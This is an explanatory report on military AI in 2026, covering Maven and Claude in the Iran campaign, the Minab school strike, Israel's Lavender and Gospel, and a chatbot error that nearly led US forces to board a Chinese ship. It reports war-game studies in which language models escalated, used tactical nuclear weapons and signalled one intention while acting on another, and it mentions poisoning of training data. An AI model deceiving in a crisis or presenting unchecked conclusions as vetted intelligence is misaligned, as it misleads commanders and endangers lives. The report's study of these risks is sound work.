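It is less clear how much of this pace was due to AI. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If Cooper was comparing numbers of targets, his comparison implies that American forces struck about 500 in a day in 2003, without Maven. The supply of aircraft and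 missiles also limits how many targets a force can strike, however quickly its staff can find them. Manson says the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI".

Claude, Anthropic's large language model, was the part of Maven that attracted most attention. Planners can use such a model to summarise reports, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. The *Washington Post* reported in March that Claude, paired with Maven, was in daily use across most of the military. The *Post* relied on three anonymous people familiar with the system, according to The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Decoder, citing the same reporting, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them.

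*How the military is using AI in war*, from CBS News, gives a more modest account. A source familiar with Claude's military uses said that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. The two accounts could both be true if other parts of Maven, such as image recognition, found most of the targets while Claude handled the text.

Some writers claim more than this evidence supports. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It cites the *Post*, but the summaries of the *Post*'s report attribute hundreds of suggested targets to Maven as a whole. In the spring, Central Command publicly confirmed that it was using a variety of AI tools but did not name them.

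The Pentagon has reported that its staff used about 20 billion tokens a day at the peak. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads or writes. CSIS's estimates imply that Maven had about 80,000 users by then, or an average of 250,000 tokens each per day. Breaking Defense gives about the same figure for a civilian who uses AI heavily, for instance to write code. So the staff were certainly using the tools, but the amount of text processed does not show whether their decisions improved.

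At the time, the Pentagon was trying to replace Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within six months. Planners kept using it during the campaign because no other large language model was yet running on the classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one to eight AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks.

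The greatest dispute is over an American strike that hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab on the first day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts reach at least 175. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November.

According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, investigators found that analysts had classified the site of an Iranian primary school as military years before the United States struck it. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and American analysts noticed the change in 2019. But they recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven, Palantir's AI system, to flag outdated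 or inconsistent information in the files on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

Maven's exact role in the strike remains uncertain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. CBS News could not establish whether Claude was involved. If the leaked findings are right, the original error was an old database entry, which could also have misled staff working on paper. As at Uruzgan, someone on the American side had information that could have prevented the deaths, but it did not change the decision.

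### Israel's target recommendations in Gaza

Israel used software to recommend targets in Gaza before the United States did so on a large scale in Iran. The two best-known systems are Lavender, which ranks people, and Gospel, which proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how both work. Lavender combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. Gospel uses drone footage, intercepted communications and data on how people move.

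Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a person must approve every lethal or destructive action, and has played down the technology by comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet. The software may be that simple, but a ranked list can still have grave consequences if officers attack the people at the top of it. The main dispute is over how carefully officers checked each name, which outsiders cannot settle without Israel's records.

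Tech Brew reports that a former chief of staff of the Israeli armed forces said one system could generate about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year. That is about 730 times as many. The increase shows why commanders wanted the system, but not how many of its recommendations were correct. It may also partly reflect a change in what Israel was willing to attack.

Lavender's recommendations are harder to check than most of Maven's detections. An analyst can look at a photograph and see whether Maven has correctly marked a tank. Membership of an armed group isn't visible in a photograph, and a fighter's relative or neighbour may have similar phone contacts, so the reviewer has to go back to the intelligence behind the score, which takes much longer.

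### Maintenance, translation and paperwork

Much military AI is not directly involved in targeting. The US Air Force uses a program called PANDA to predict which aircraft parts are likely to fail, so that mechanics can replace them first. The company Primer sells software that finds, translates and summarises Russian speech in radio traffic. Engineers are automating parts of aerial refuelling, and researchers use AI opponents in war games to find tactics that officers have missed.

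Armed forces also use AI for administrative work. The Pentagon's policies are more than 100 times as long as *War and Peace*, so it built a search tool, GAMECHANGER, that finds the relevant rules and shows where they conflict. The German armed forces use a similar program, iFinder, which can also draft text. By September 2026 the Pentagon was extending Maven to logistics, unit readiness, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The Pentagon was also testing AI for drafting contracts and giving legal advice, with people still involved.

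The benefits of the office tools are uncertain. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, the Pentagon announced that its use of AI had grown by 1,775%, to nearly 19 times the earlier level, but fewer than half of its employees were using it and the quality of the work remained unproven. Such a large percentage increase is easier to achieve when few people used the technology before.

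These tools get little public attention. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that they deserve more because people who grow used to AI in routine work may come to value speed over careful thought. An error in a supply forecast is less visible than the bombing of a school, but in wartime it could leave a unit without ammunition.

### The case against saying "AI"

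Wood and colleagues survey all these uses to argue that the debate about "military AI" goes wrong because the term covers systems with little in common, so a criticism of one often does not apply to another. They want people to name the type of system they mean and what it is for. The table gives some of their examples.

| Type of system | A main worry about it |
|---|---|
| Face recognition | False matches, which may be more common for some ethnic groups |
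| Translation of intercepted speech | Harmless local expressions that sound suspicious to the software |
| Target recommendation | People handing over the moral decision about who may be killed |
| Software that steers a drone in the last part of an attack | Poor reliability in recognising the target |
| Predictive maintenance | Missing data from the worst failures, because the aircraft was destroyed |
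| Language models for staff work | Invented facts, or small changes to words that have a legal meaning |

The fear that officers will defer to Lavender about whom to kill is not a reason to object to software that predicts engine failures, and the Air Force's success with engines would not be evidence that Lavender's scores are right. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues suggests that much of the public already draws such distinctions.

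The argument has limits, because different systems can share a component. A language model that changes a key term when it summarises a regulation might also change a detail when it summarises an intelligence report. Wood and colleagues themselves apply several criticisms to language models in general, including the risk that an enemy plants misleading text in the models' training data. Old or wrong data can affect almost any of the systems in the table.

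The Pentagon is also making the categories harder to separate. When one platform handles images, targets, supplies and budgets, critics can no longer discuss the targeting software as a separate product. They can still ask about each function, including what it produces, who checks the output, and what happens if it is wrong.

### Does faster analysis cure overload?

Decision support helps with the original problem, that nobody had time to watch the video. Whether it leaves people less overloaded depends on how commanders use the time saved. Cukor estimated that staff spent 3% of their time on analysis, which is 18 minutes in a ten-hour day. If software cuts the time spent collecting data to half the day, five hours remain for analysis, or about 17 times as much. Each possible target then gets about 17 times as much attention if the number of targets stays the same, but less than before if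 that number rises more than 17-fold.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to check whether each one is legitimate. Short reviews leave more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The American armed forces have not published how long staff spent on each target in Iran, so outsiders cannot tell how common hasty reviews were.

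Stanley disagrees that speed must increase mistakes. He argues that people and machines make different errors and can catch each other's, and that the combination could save lives. That is possible, but only if people have enough time and information to disagree with the software. In May he said his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but "can we keep up?", referring to computing power. The Pentagon can buy computing power more easily than it can hire experienced analysts.

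In Iran, finding targets eventually stopped being the main difficulty. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted their target list, although Iran was still fighting. The war had also shown that planners needed better 90-day forecasts of their ammunition stocks. Feldstein believes that leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for progress towards winning, which the targeting systems do not assess.

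Designers could also make the software help with reviewing. It could warn an officer that the record of a target is several years old, or that another database describes the building as a school. Some of Central Command's staff apparently believed that Maven already did this. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He also wants armed forces to check the results of their strikes, because otherwise they cannot know whether AI is making their decisions better or worse.

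## What goes wrong when AI helps people decide in war?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had described its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Shortly before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that the analyst behind it had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the incident public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

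CNN's story depends on anonymous sources, and some parts are better supported than others. The table draws on the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) and on the summary in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

| Part of the story | Support for it |
|---|---|
| American forces planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
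| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | One of those two, and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was carrying, and where it was going | Unknown |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one | Unknown |

The claim about a war is therefore one person's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been a serious provocation, but nobody outside Beijing knows how China would have responded.

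The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. A Defense Department official said "we do not comment on specific intelligence reports", according to Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. Later in September, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and the strike on the school in Minab, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that two senior House Democrats cited the ship incident in a letter on 29 October, which was mainly about President Trump's own use of chatbots and asked for a briefing by 11 November. Both letters cite press reports, so they add political weight to CNN's account but no new evidence.

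### How a chatbot's answer became an intelligence report

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account of the error. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into the chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals from classified databases and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

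The first error could have several causes. Language models sometimes invent facts and state them as fluently as true ones, which engineers call hallucination. The senators wrote only of a "potential AI-hallucination". The chatbot may instead have misread an ambiguous manifest entry, since many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps, have both civilian and nuclear uses. Or it may have connected the ship with intercepted messages about a different one. A model could make either of the last two mistakes without inventing anything.

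The formatting may have done more damage than the original error, because officers who receive a report in the official format reasonably assume that a trained person has weighed the sources. A language model can produce that format in seconds without anyone weighing them. CNN's sources also said that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single set of standards for verifying the output.

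The reported error in Minab was an out-of-date record, which even an accurate summary would have repeated. A July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites press reports that investigators had submitted their work in April and that senior defence officials were still reviewing it.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose software screens 10,000 ship cargoes, 10 of which contain weapons parts. It catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it will flag 9.5 dangerous cargoes and about 500 harmless ones. An officer who hears that the software is "95% accurate" might think a flagged cargo is 95% likely to contain weapons parts, but the probability is less than 2%.

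Most alarms are false because real targets are rare, as with software that looks for missile launchers in satellite images. Better software helps, but even if it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the harmless cargoes, about five in six flags would still be wrong.

The analyst probably did not pick the Chinese ship at random, so these figures do not give the odds that it carries weapons parts. If intelligence staff already had grounds for suspicion, and one in ten ships that look so suspicious carries weapons parts, a flag from the same software would be right about two times in three. How likely an alarm is to be right depends on how likely the danger was beforehand, and a chatbot's answer seldom includes an estimate of that.

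A second check greatly improves the odds if it is independent of the first. Suppose another method, with the same error rates but different evidence, examines the 509 flagged cargoes. It will flag about 34, of which nine are dangerous. A third such check leaves about ten, nearly all of them dangerous. But asking the same chatbot again, or having it write up its own answer, adds no evidence. When the analyst turned the chatbot's conclusion into a formal report, the case against the ship looked stronger to everyone who read it, although the evidence had not changed.

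### When people trust the machine too much

Human checks also fail if the people doing them tend to agree with the machine, a tendency called automation bias. The best-documented deaths from automation bias in war came during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly had failed.

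According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The Army had fully trained the crew, but the training concentrated on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

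In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the campaign while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles, so friendly flights outnumbered real targets by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a system that rarely made mistakes would have had many chances to fire on its own side.

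Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, whereas modern AI learns from data, but operators face much the same choice with both. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied that choice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

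People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

The participants were members of the public with nobody's life at stake, so the size of these effects may be quite different among trained soldiers. The curve is still a warning for an organisation that has just given AI tools to a very large number of people, since many of them will know only a little. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, expects the problem to be worst among young personnel and among leaders without military experience. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, she also warns of the opposite mistake, that soldiers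 who have learned to believe nothing their AI tools produce may be unable to act at all.

### Language models in war games

Officers can also ask a language model what to do next. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider, tested what models might recommend by having them play a war game. Each model controlled eight fictional countries at once. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack.

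All five models in the study, which are now obsolete, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent model was a raw version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, so its behavior is weak evidence about the products that armed forces buy.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a different game with much better models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. They reasoned about their opponent's beliefs and sometimes signalled one intention but acted on another. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in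 or withdrew, even when losing badly, although some reduced the level of violence.

Better reasoning evidently did not make the models more restrained, at least in this game. But a game about a nuclear crisis encourages nuclear moves, and the models may have treated it as fiction. Payne also had no human players for comparison, and people who play such games can be reckless too. In a war game that Schneider describes, human players on the brink of nuclear conflict received a cyberweapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. Many relied on it even though the game's instructions told them that its effects were uncertain, and players who overrated cyberweapons were more likely to strike first at nuclear arsenals. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to do so.

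In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues, again including Schneider, gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models that simulated teams of such experts. The models and the people agreed on much of the overall strategy but differed significantly on particular actions. The models also hardly changed their behaviour when the researchers described the simulated players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Such traits would presumably have caused arguments in real teams.

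Instructions can change how models behave in war games. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter added two simple, non-technical measures to an earlier war game and substantially reduced the escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. Their result also means that a model's advice on war can depend heavily on how someone set it up, which the officer reading the advice may not know.

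Most present uses are more modest, such as asking a model to summarise reports or list options. A staff officer still chooses between the options, and war games between models don't measure how that officer would choose. The games are evidence against letting a model decide alone. They are also a reason to examine which options a model leaves out, because a tired staff may not think of backing down if the model never suggests it.

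### Does reliance on AI weaken judgment?

People can catch a chatbot's mistakes only if they know the subject well enough to notice them. In *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, Tucker fears that the Pentagon's rapid adoption of commercial tools will weaken its ability to tell fact from fiction. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on adapting its forces, told him that officers must remain able to criticise what AI shows them so that they are not "fooled by a sort of false presentation of things".

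The evidence comes mostly from other professions. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office workers who used AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they cannot show that AI caused the difference. People may sensibly think less about tasks they know the software does well.

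Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish clinics where experienced doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed during those months, such as the workload or the kind of patients examined without AI. But if AI caused the decline, skills can fade within months, even in people who have used them for years.

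Intelligence analysts who rely on AI may plausibly lose the skill to work without it, but this has not been proven. The risk would be greatest for new recruits, who might never learn to read a cargo manifest without help. Armed forces could measure the effect cheaply by giving analysts an occasional exercise without AI and comparing the results from year to year.

### How well do people do without the software?

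People have made the same mistakes without AI. In 1993 American officials were certain that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks. When Saudi and American inspectors searched the cargo in the Saudi port of Dammam, they found none of the chemicals. The error lasted longer than the one in 2026 and led to a public quarrel with China.

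Distrusting machines is not always safer either. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. If they had trusted the computer, the captain might not have fired.

The right comparison is therefore with unaided staff who have the same task and equally little time. Suppose inspectors can open only 509 of the 10,000 cargoes in the earlier example. Choosing at random, they will find about 0.5 dangerous cargoes on average. If they open the ones the software flags, they will find 9.5, or nearly 19 times as many. The software is very useful for deciding which cargoes to inspect, but its flags are nearly useless as grounds for an attack because 98% of them are wrong.

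There is little public evidence from military work. In experiments the US Air Force ran in 2025, software and officers separately planned responses to simulated battles. Major General Robert Claude said that in one round the software produced ten plans in seconds while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The Air Force later reported that in another round, 97% of the plans from the best software were workable, compared with 48% of the people's plans.

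The result is striking, but it compares the best software with the human teams as a whole, and it comes from an organisation that wants to adopt the technology. Battle planning of this kind also has clearer right answers than judging a foreign ship's cargo. The result also doesn't show how well people perform when they check the software's plans, which is how armed forces say they will use the software.

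Research outside the armed forces suggests that human checking of the AI is the weak point. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI was more accurate than the people, they tended to make the result worse by overruling it at the wrong times. The combination usually beat both when the people were more accurate.

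*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom were given GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, these consultants worked faster and better than those without it. On a task the researchers had designed so that the model would get it wrong, about 84% of the unaided consultants found the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those using AI. Newer models would solve many tasks that GPT-4 got wrong, but they still fail at others, and users seldom know in advance which.

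### Which remedies work?

The senators want professional standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", especially when the product might lead to action against a nuclear power. No standard can prevent every error, and analysts working without AI make errors too. A practical standard would require a person to check each essential claim against the original source before anyone acts on it, and to mark which parts of a report came from AI. In the case of the Chinese ship, someone would have had to read the manifest, which would probably have exposed an invented or misread cargo, though not a false manifest.

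Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. In flight simulator experiments published in 2001, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that crews of two were about as prone to automation bias as people flying alone. Skitka and colleagues (2000) reduced errors by telling participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. So requiring someone to sign a targeting file may do little to prevent errors unless they expect to be asked later what they checked.

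Training works better when it includes software failures. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues, in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), taught students to run a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Some saw the software make mistakes during training, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen mistakes checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though some people in both groups still followed a wrong one. This fits the British finding that the Patriot crew had not practised recognising false alarms. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a brief introduction to AI could leave people more trusting than no training at all.

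Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by asking participants to decide for themselves first or making them wait for the AI's suggestion. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received an explanation with each suggestion. They also disliked these designs the most. A commander in a hurry might well order staff to switch them off.

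Tests should measure how well staff and software perform together, because software that is accurate in a laboratory can still mislead the people who use it. A useful test would plant a few false records among many true ones, include rare targets in realistic proportions, and count how often staff catch the errors at wartime speed. It should also include a group working without the software. Armed forces could do this in exercises they already run, and they would learn more than from another comparison of how quickly staff produce plans with and without the software.

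After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A checker that relies on the same outdated database will confirm the same mistake, so its value depends on access to other evidence. Central Command has not published how many errors the new checks have caught.

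The danger of taking extra time depends on the situation. The Patriot crew had a minute, and if the object on the screen had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. A merchant ship takes days to cross the Arabian Sea, so a navy can follow it while an analyst rereads the manifest.

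## Have the dramatic warnings distorted defence priorities?

Warnings distort defence priorities if they lead officials to direct money, rules or attention where a sober assessment would not. Evidence of distortion would have to show that the warning contributed to a decision and that a calm official with the same information would have decided differently. A bad decision that follows a loud warning is not enough, because armed forces also make poor choices out of habit, to protect local jobs, or to meet a deadline.

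The warnings about AI also conflict. People who fear losing an AI race want the Pentagon to hurry, while people who fear killer robots or an uncontrolled superintelligence mostly want it to slow down. In Washington in 2026, those who wanted it to hurry had more influence.

### The race in the Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a memo on AI strategy. In it Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, tells the armed forces to become "AI-first" and describes the change as a race. He writes that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend, so Hegseth accepts that some systems will not fully do so.

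Hegseth writes that the United States has a lead and must build on it, whereas the officials who warned of a missile gap claimed that it was behind. In the unclassified text, he names no rival country, gives no estimate of what any rival is doing, and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. He assumes that there is a race and draws conclusions from that.

The idea of killer robots does not seem to have shaped the plan much either. Of the seven flagship projects, one is meant to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another builds AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). The rest cover simulation, faster use of technical intelligence, deterrence, chatbots for three million staff, and agents for office work. Armed forces already use AI for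 roughly these purposes. The projects themselves are therefore weak evidence of distortion, though the conditions Hegseth attaches to them are stronger evidence.

| What Hegseth orders | What it could mean for testing |
|---|---|
| New commercial models ready for use within 30 days of public release | At most a month to check each version for military work |
| A monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute | Testing rules that exist only as Pentagon policy become optional |
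| Monthly reports on how fast the main projects deploy AI | Managers get credit for speed, while nobody counts the errors that testing prevents |
| A funding review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI | Fewer chances to compare staff with and without the software |
| A clause allowing "any lawful use" in AI contracts within 180 days | Suppliers can no longer rule out a lawful use because they think the model is unready |

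It is unclear whether Hegseth wants to make testing quicker and easier or sees it as an obstacle. He wants to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, testing and certification, among other things, which could mean the former. But his list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the latter. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he used much the same list, called the barriers "operational risks" and said "we are blowing up these barriers".

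The memo does not abolish testing. The board cannot waive requirements set by law, and Hegseth also asks for measures of how much AI helps with missions. But many of the safeguards are only policy, including Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons. The board therefore appears able to waive the directive, though the memo does not single it out.

A reasonable case for adopting AI quickly doesn't depend on a race. Annett and Giordano note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. If approving a harmless program takes a year, the delay is wasteful regardless of what China is doing.

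The case for deploying new models quickly is much weaker for some uses than for others. Suppose a new model provides 10 more units of value a month than the old one, and proper testing takes two months and catches half of all serious flaws. The delay then loses 20 units of value. If a flaw in an office assistant would do 20 units of harm, testing can prevent 10 at most and is not worth the wait. If a flaw in software that recommends targets would do 2,000 units of harm, testing prevents 1,000 times the probability of a flaw, on average, and is worth the wait once that probability exceeds 2%. A 30-day standard therefore makes sense for the assistant but could be reckless for the targeting software, and under a sober assessment the two would have different deadlines. The clearest sign of distortion in the memo is that Hegseth applies the idea of a race to everything.

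### The testing office and the AGI committee

The Pentagon had already cut back its independent testers. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not want the armed services to be the only judges of their own weapons. The services run most of the tests, while the office checks whether the tests are realistic and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to 46. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, about half of one per cent of what the Pentagon later requested for AI.

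Talk of an AI race does not seem to have caused the cut to independent testing, though it may have made the loss easier to accept. Hegseth justified the cut as the removal of duplicated work, seven months before the AI memo, and it also applied to tests of ships and aircraft. The cut is still hard to defend on a sober assessment, because anyone who expects to field AI faster should want more independent testing.

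Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, blame the warnings more directly. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used the supposed arms race and speculation about human extinction to replace established safety engineering with vaguer methods of their own, and so lowered the standard that military AI has to meet.

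Their best evidence is that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped to found modern risk analysis while the United States was in a real arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life, which gave engineers a number to check designs against. If Americans could set such limits during the Cold War, a race with China is a poor excuse for having none. Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for military AI.

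Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This goes too far if the question is whether a tool helps, since the alternative is usually a tired officer. But a tool can outperform that officer and still be too dangerous to use, so a separate limit is useful.

They show that companies and safety groups talk in a certain way, but not that the talk changed a military standard. Hegseth's later memo supports their argument about the race, because he explicitly accepts more risk for the sake of speed. It does not support their argument about extinction, which he does not mention.

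Warnings about superintelligence had one direct result. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026 to study advanced AI, including AGI, and to propose how the department should evaluate and control it. The committee's report is due by the end of January 2027, so Congress cannot yet judge its work. It would be hard to call the committee a distortion of priorities, because it costs very little and, given how quickly forecasts changed in 2026, even a sceptic could think the subject worth some of officials' time.

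### Selling with the China story

Companies have used the race with China to ask for public money since at least 2017. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The story is second-hand and relies on the memory of people who were there. If Altman did say it, the claim went well beyond the evidence, because nine years later there is no good sign of such a programme.

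Others made the argument openly. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, he ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* declaring that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive used similar language, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

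These companies stood to gain, but the contracts do not show that warnings about China won them. Commanders wanted Palantir's Maven system because it saved their staff work. To show distortion, a critic would need a case in which the Pentagon paid for something that performed badly, or passed over a better offer, because somebody had invoked China. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the technology also improved enormously in those years.

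AI companies and investors also use the threat of China to argue against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements with a similar message. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to each of its proposals, including looser copyright rules for training data.

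*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, collects more of these submissions. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models, in the name of national security. Anthropic, which usually favours regulation, urged officials to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" within government. Abiri's name for the bargain is the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules in order to win. He argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

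1. Going faster produces a lead that lasts.
2. Regulation slows a country down substantially.
3. The lead adds more to national security than the missing rules take away.

Abiri thinks all three are false. On the lead, he points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a set of tests shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the cost of rules, he draws largely on environmental law, where studies have found that regulation had small effects on competitiveness and led to some new inventions. On security, he expects unregulated AI to give hostile states and terrorists better tools for propaganda, hacking and biological weapons.

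The argument about the lead is the strongest, but it can also support the opposite conclusion, because a lead of only a few months can be lost through a few months' delay. Much depends on how a rule causes delay. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. A test that holds up every release by a month reduces the lead to six months and no further. A rule that slows research by 10% loses a month of progress in every ten, which eliminates the lead in just under six years. Companies that warn about regulation rarely explain which kind of delay they mean, and the safety tests in SB 1047 look more like the first kind.

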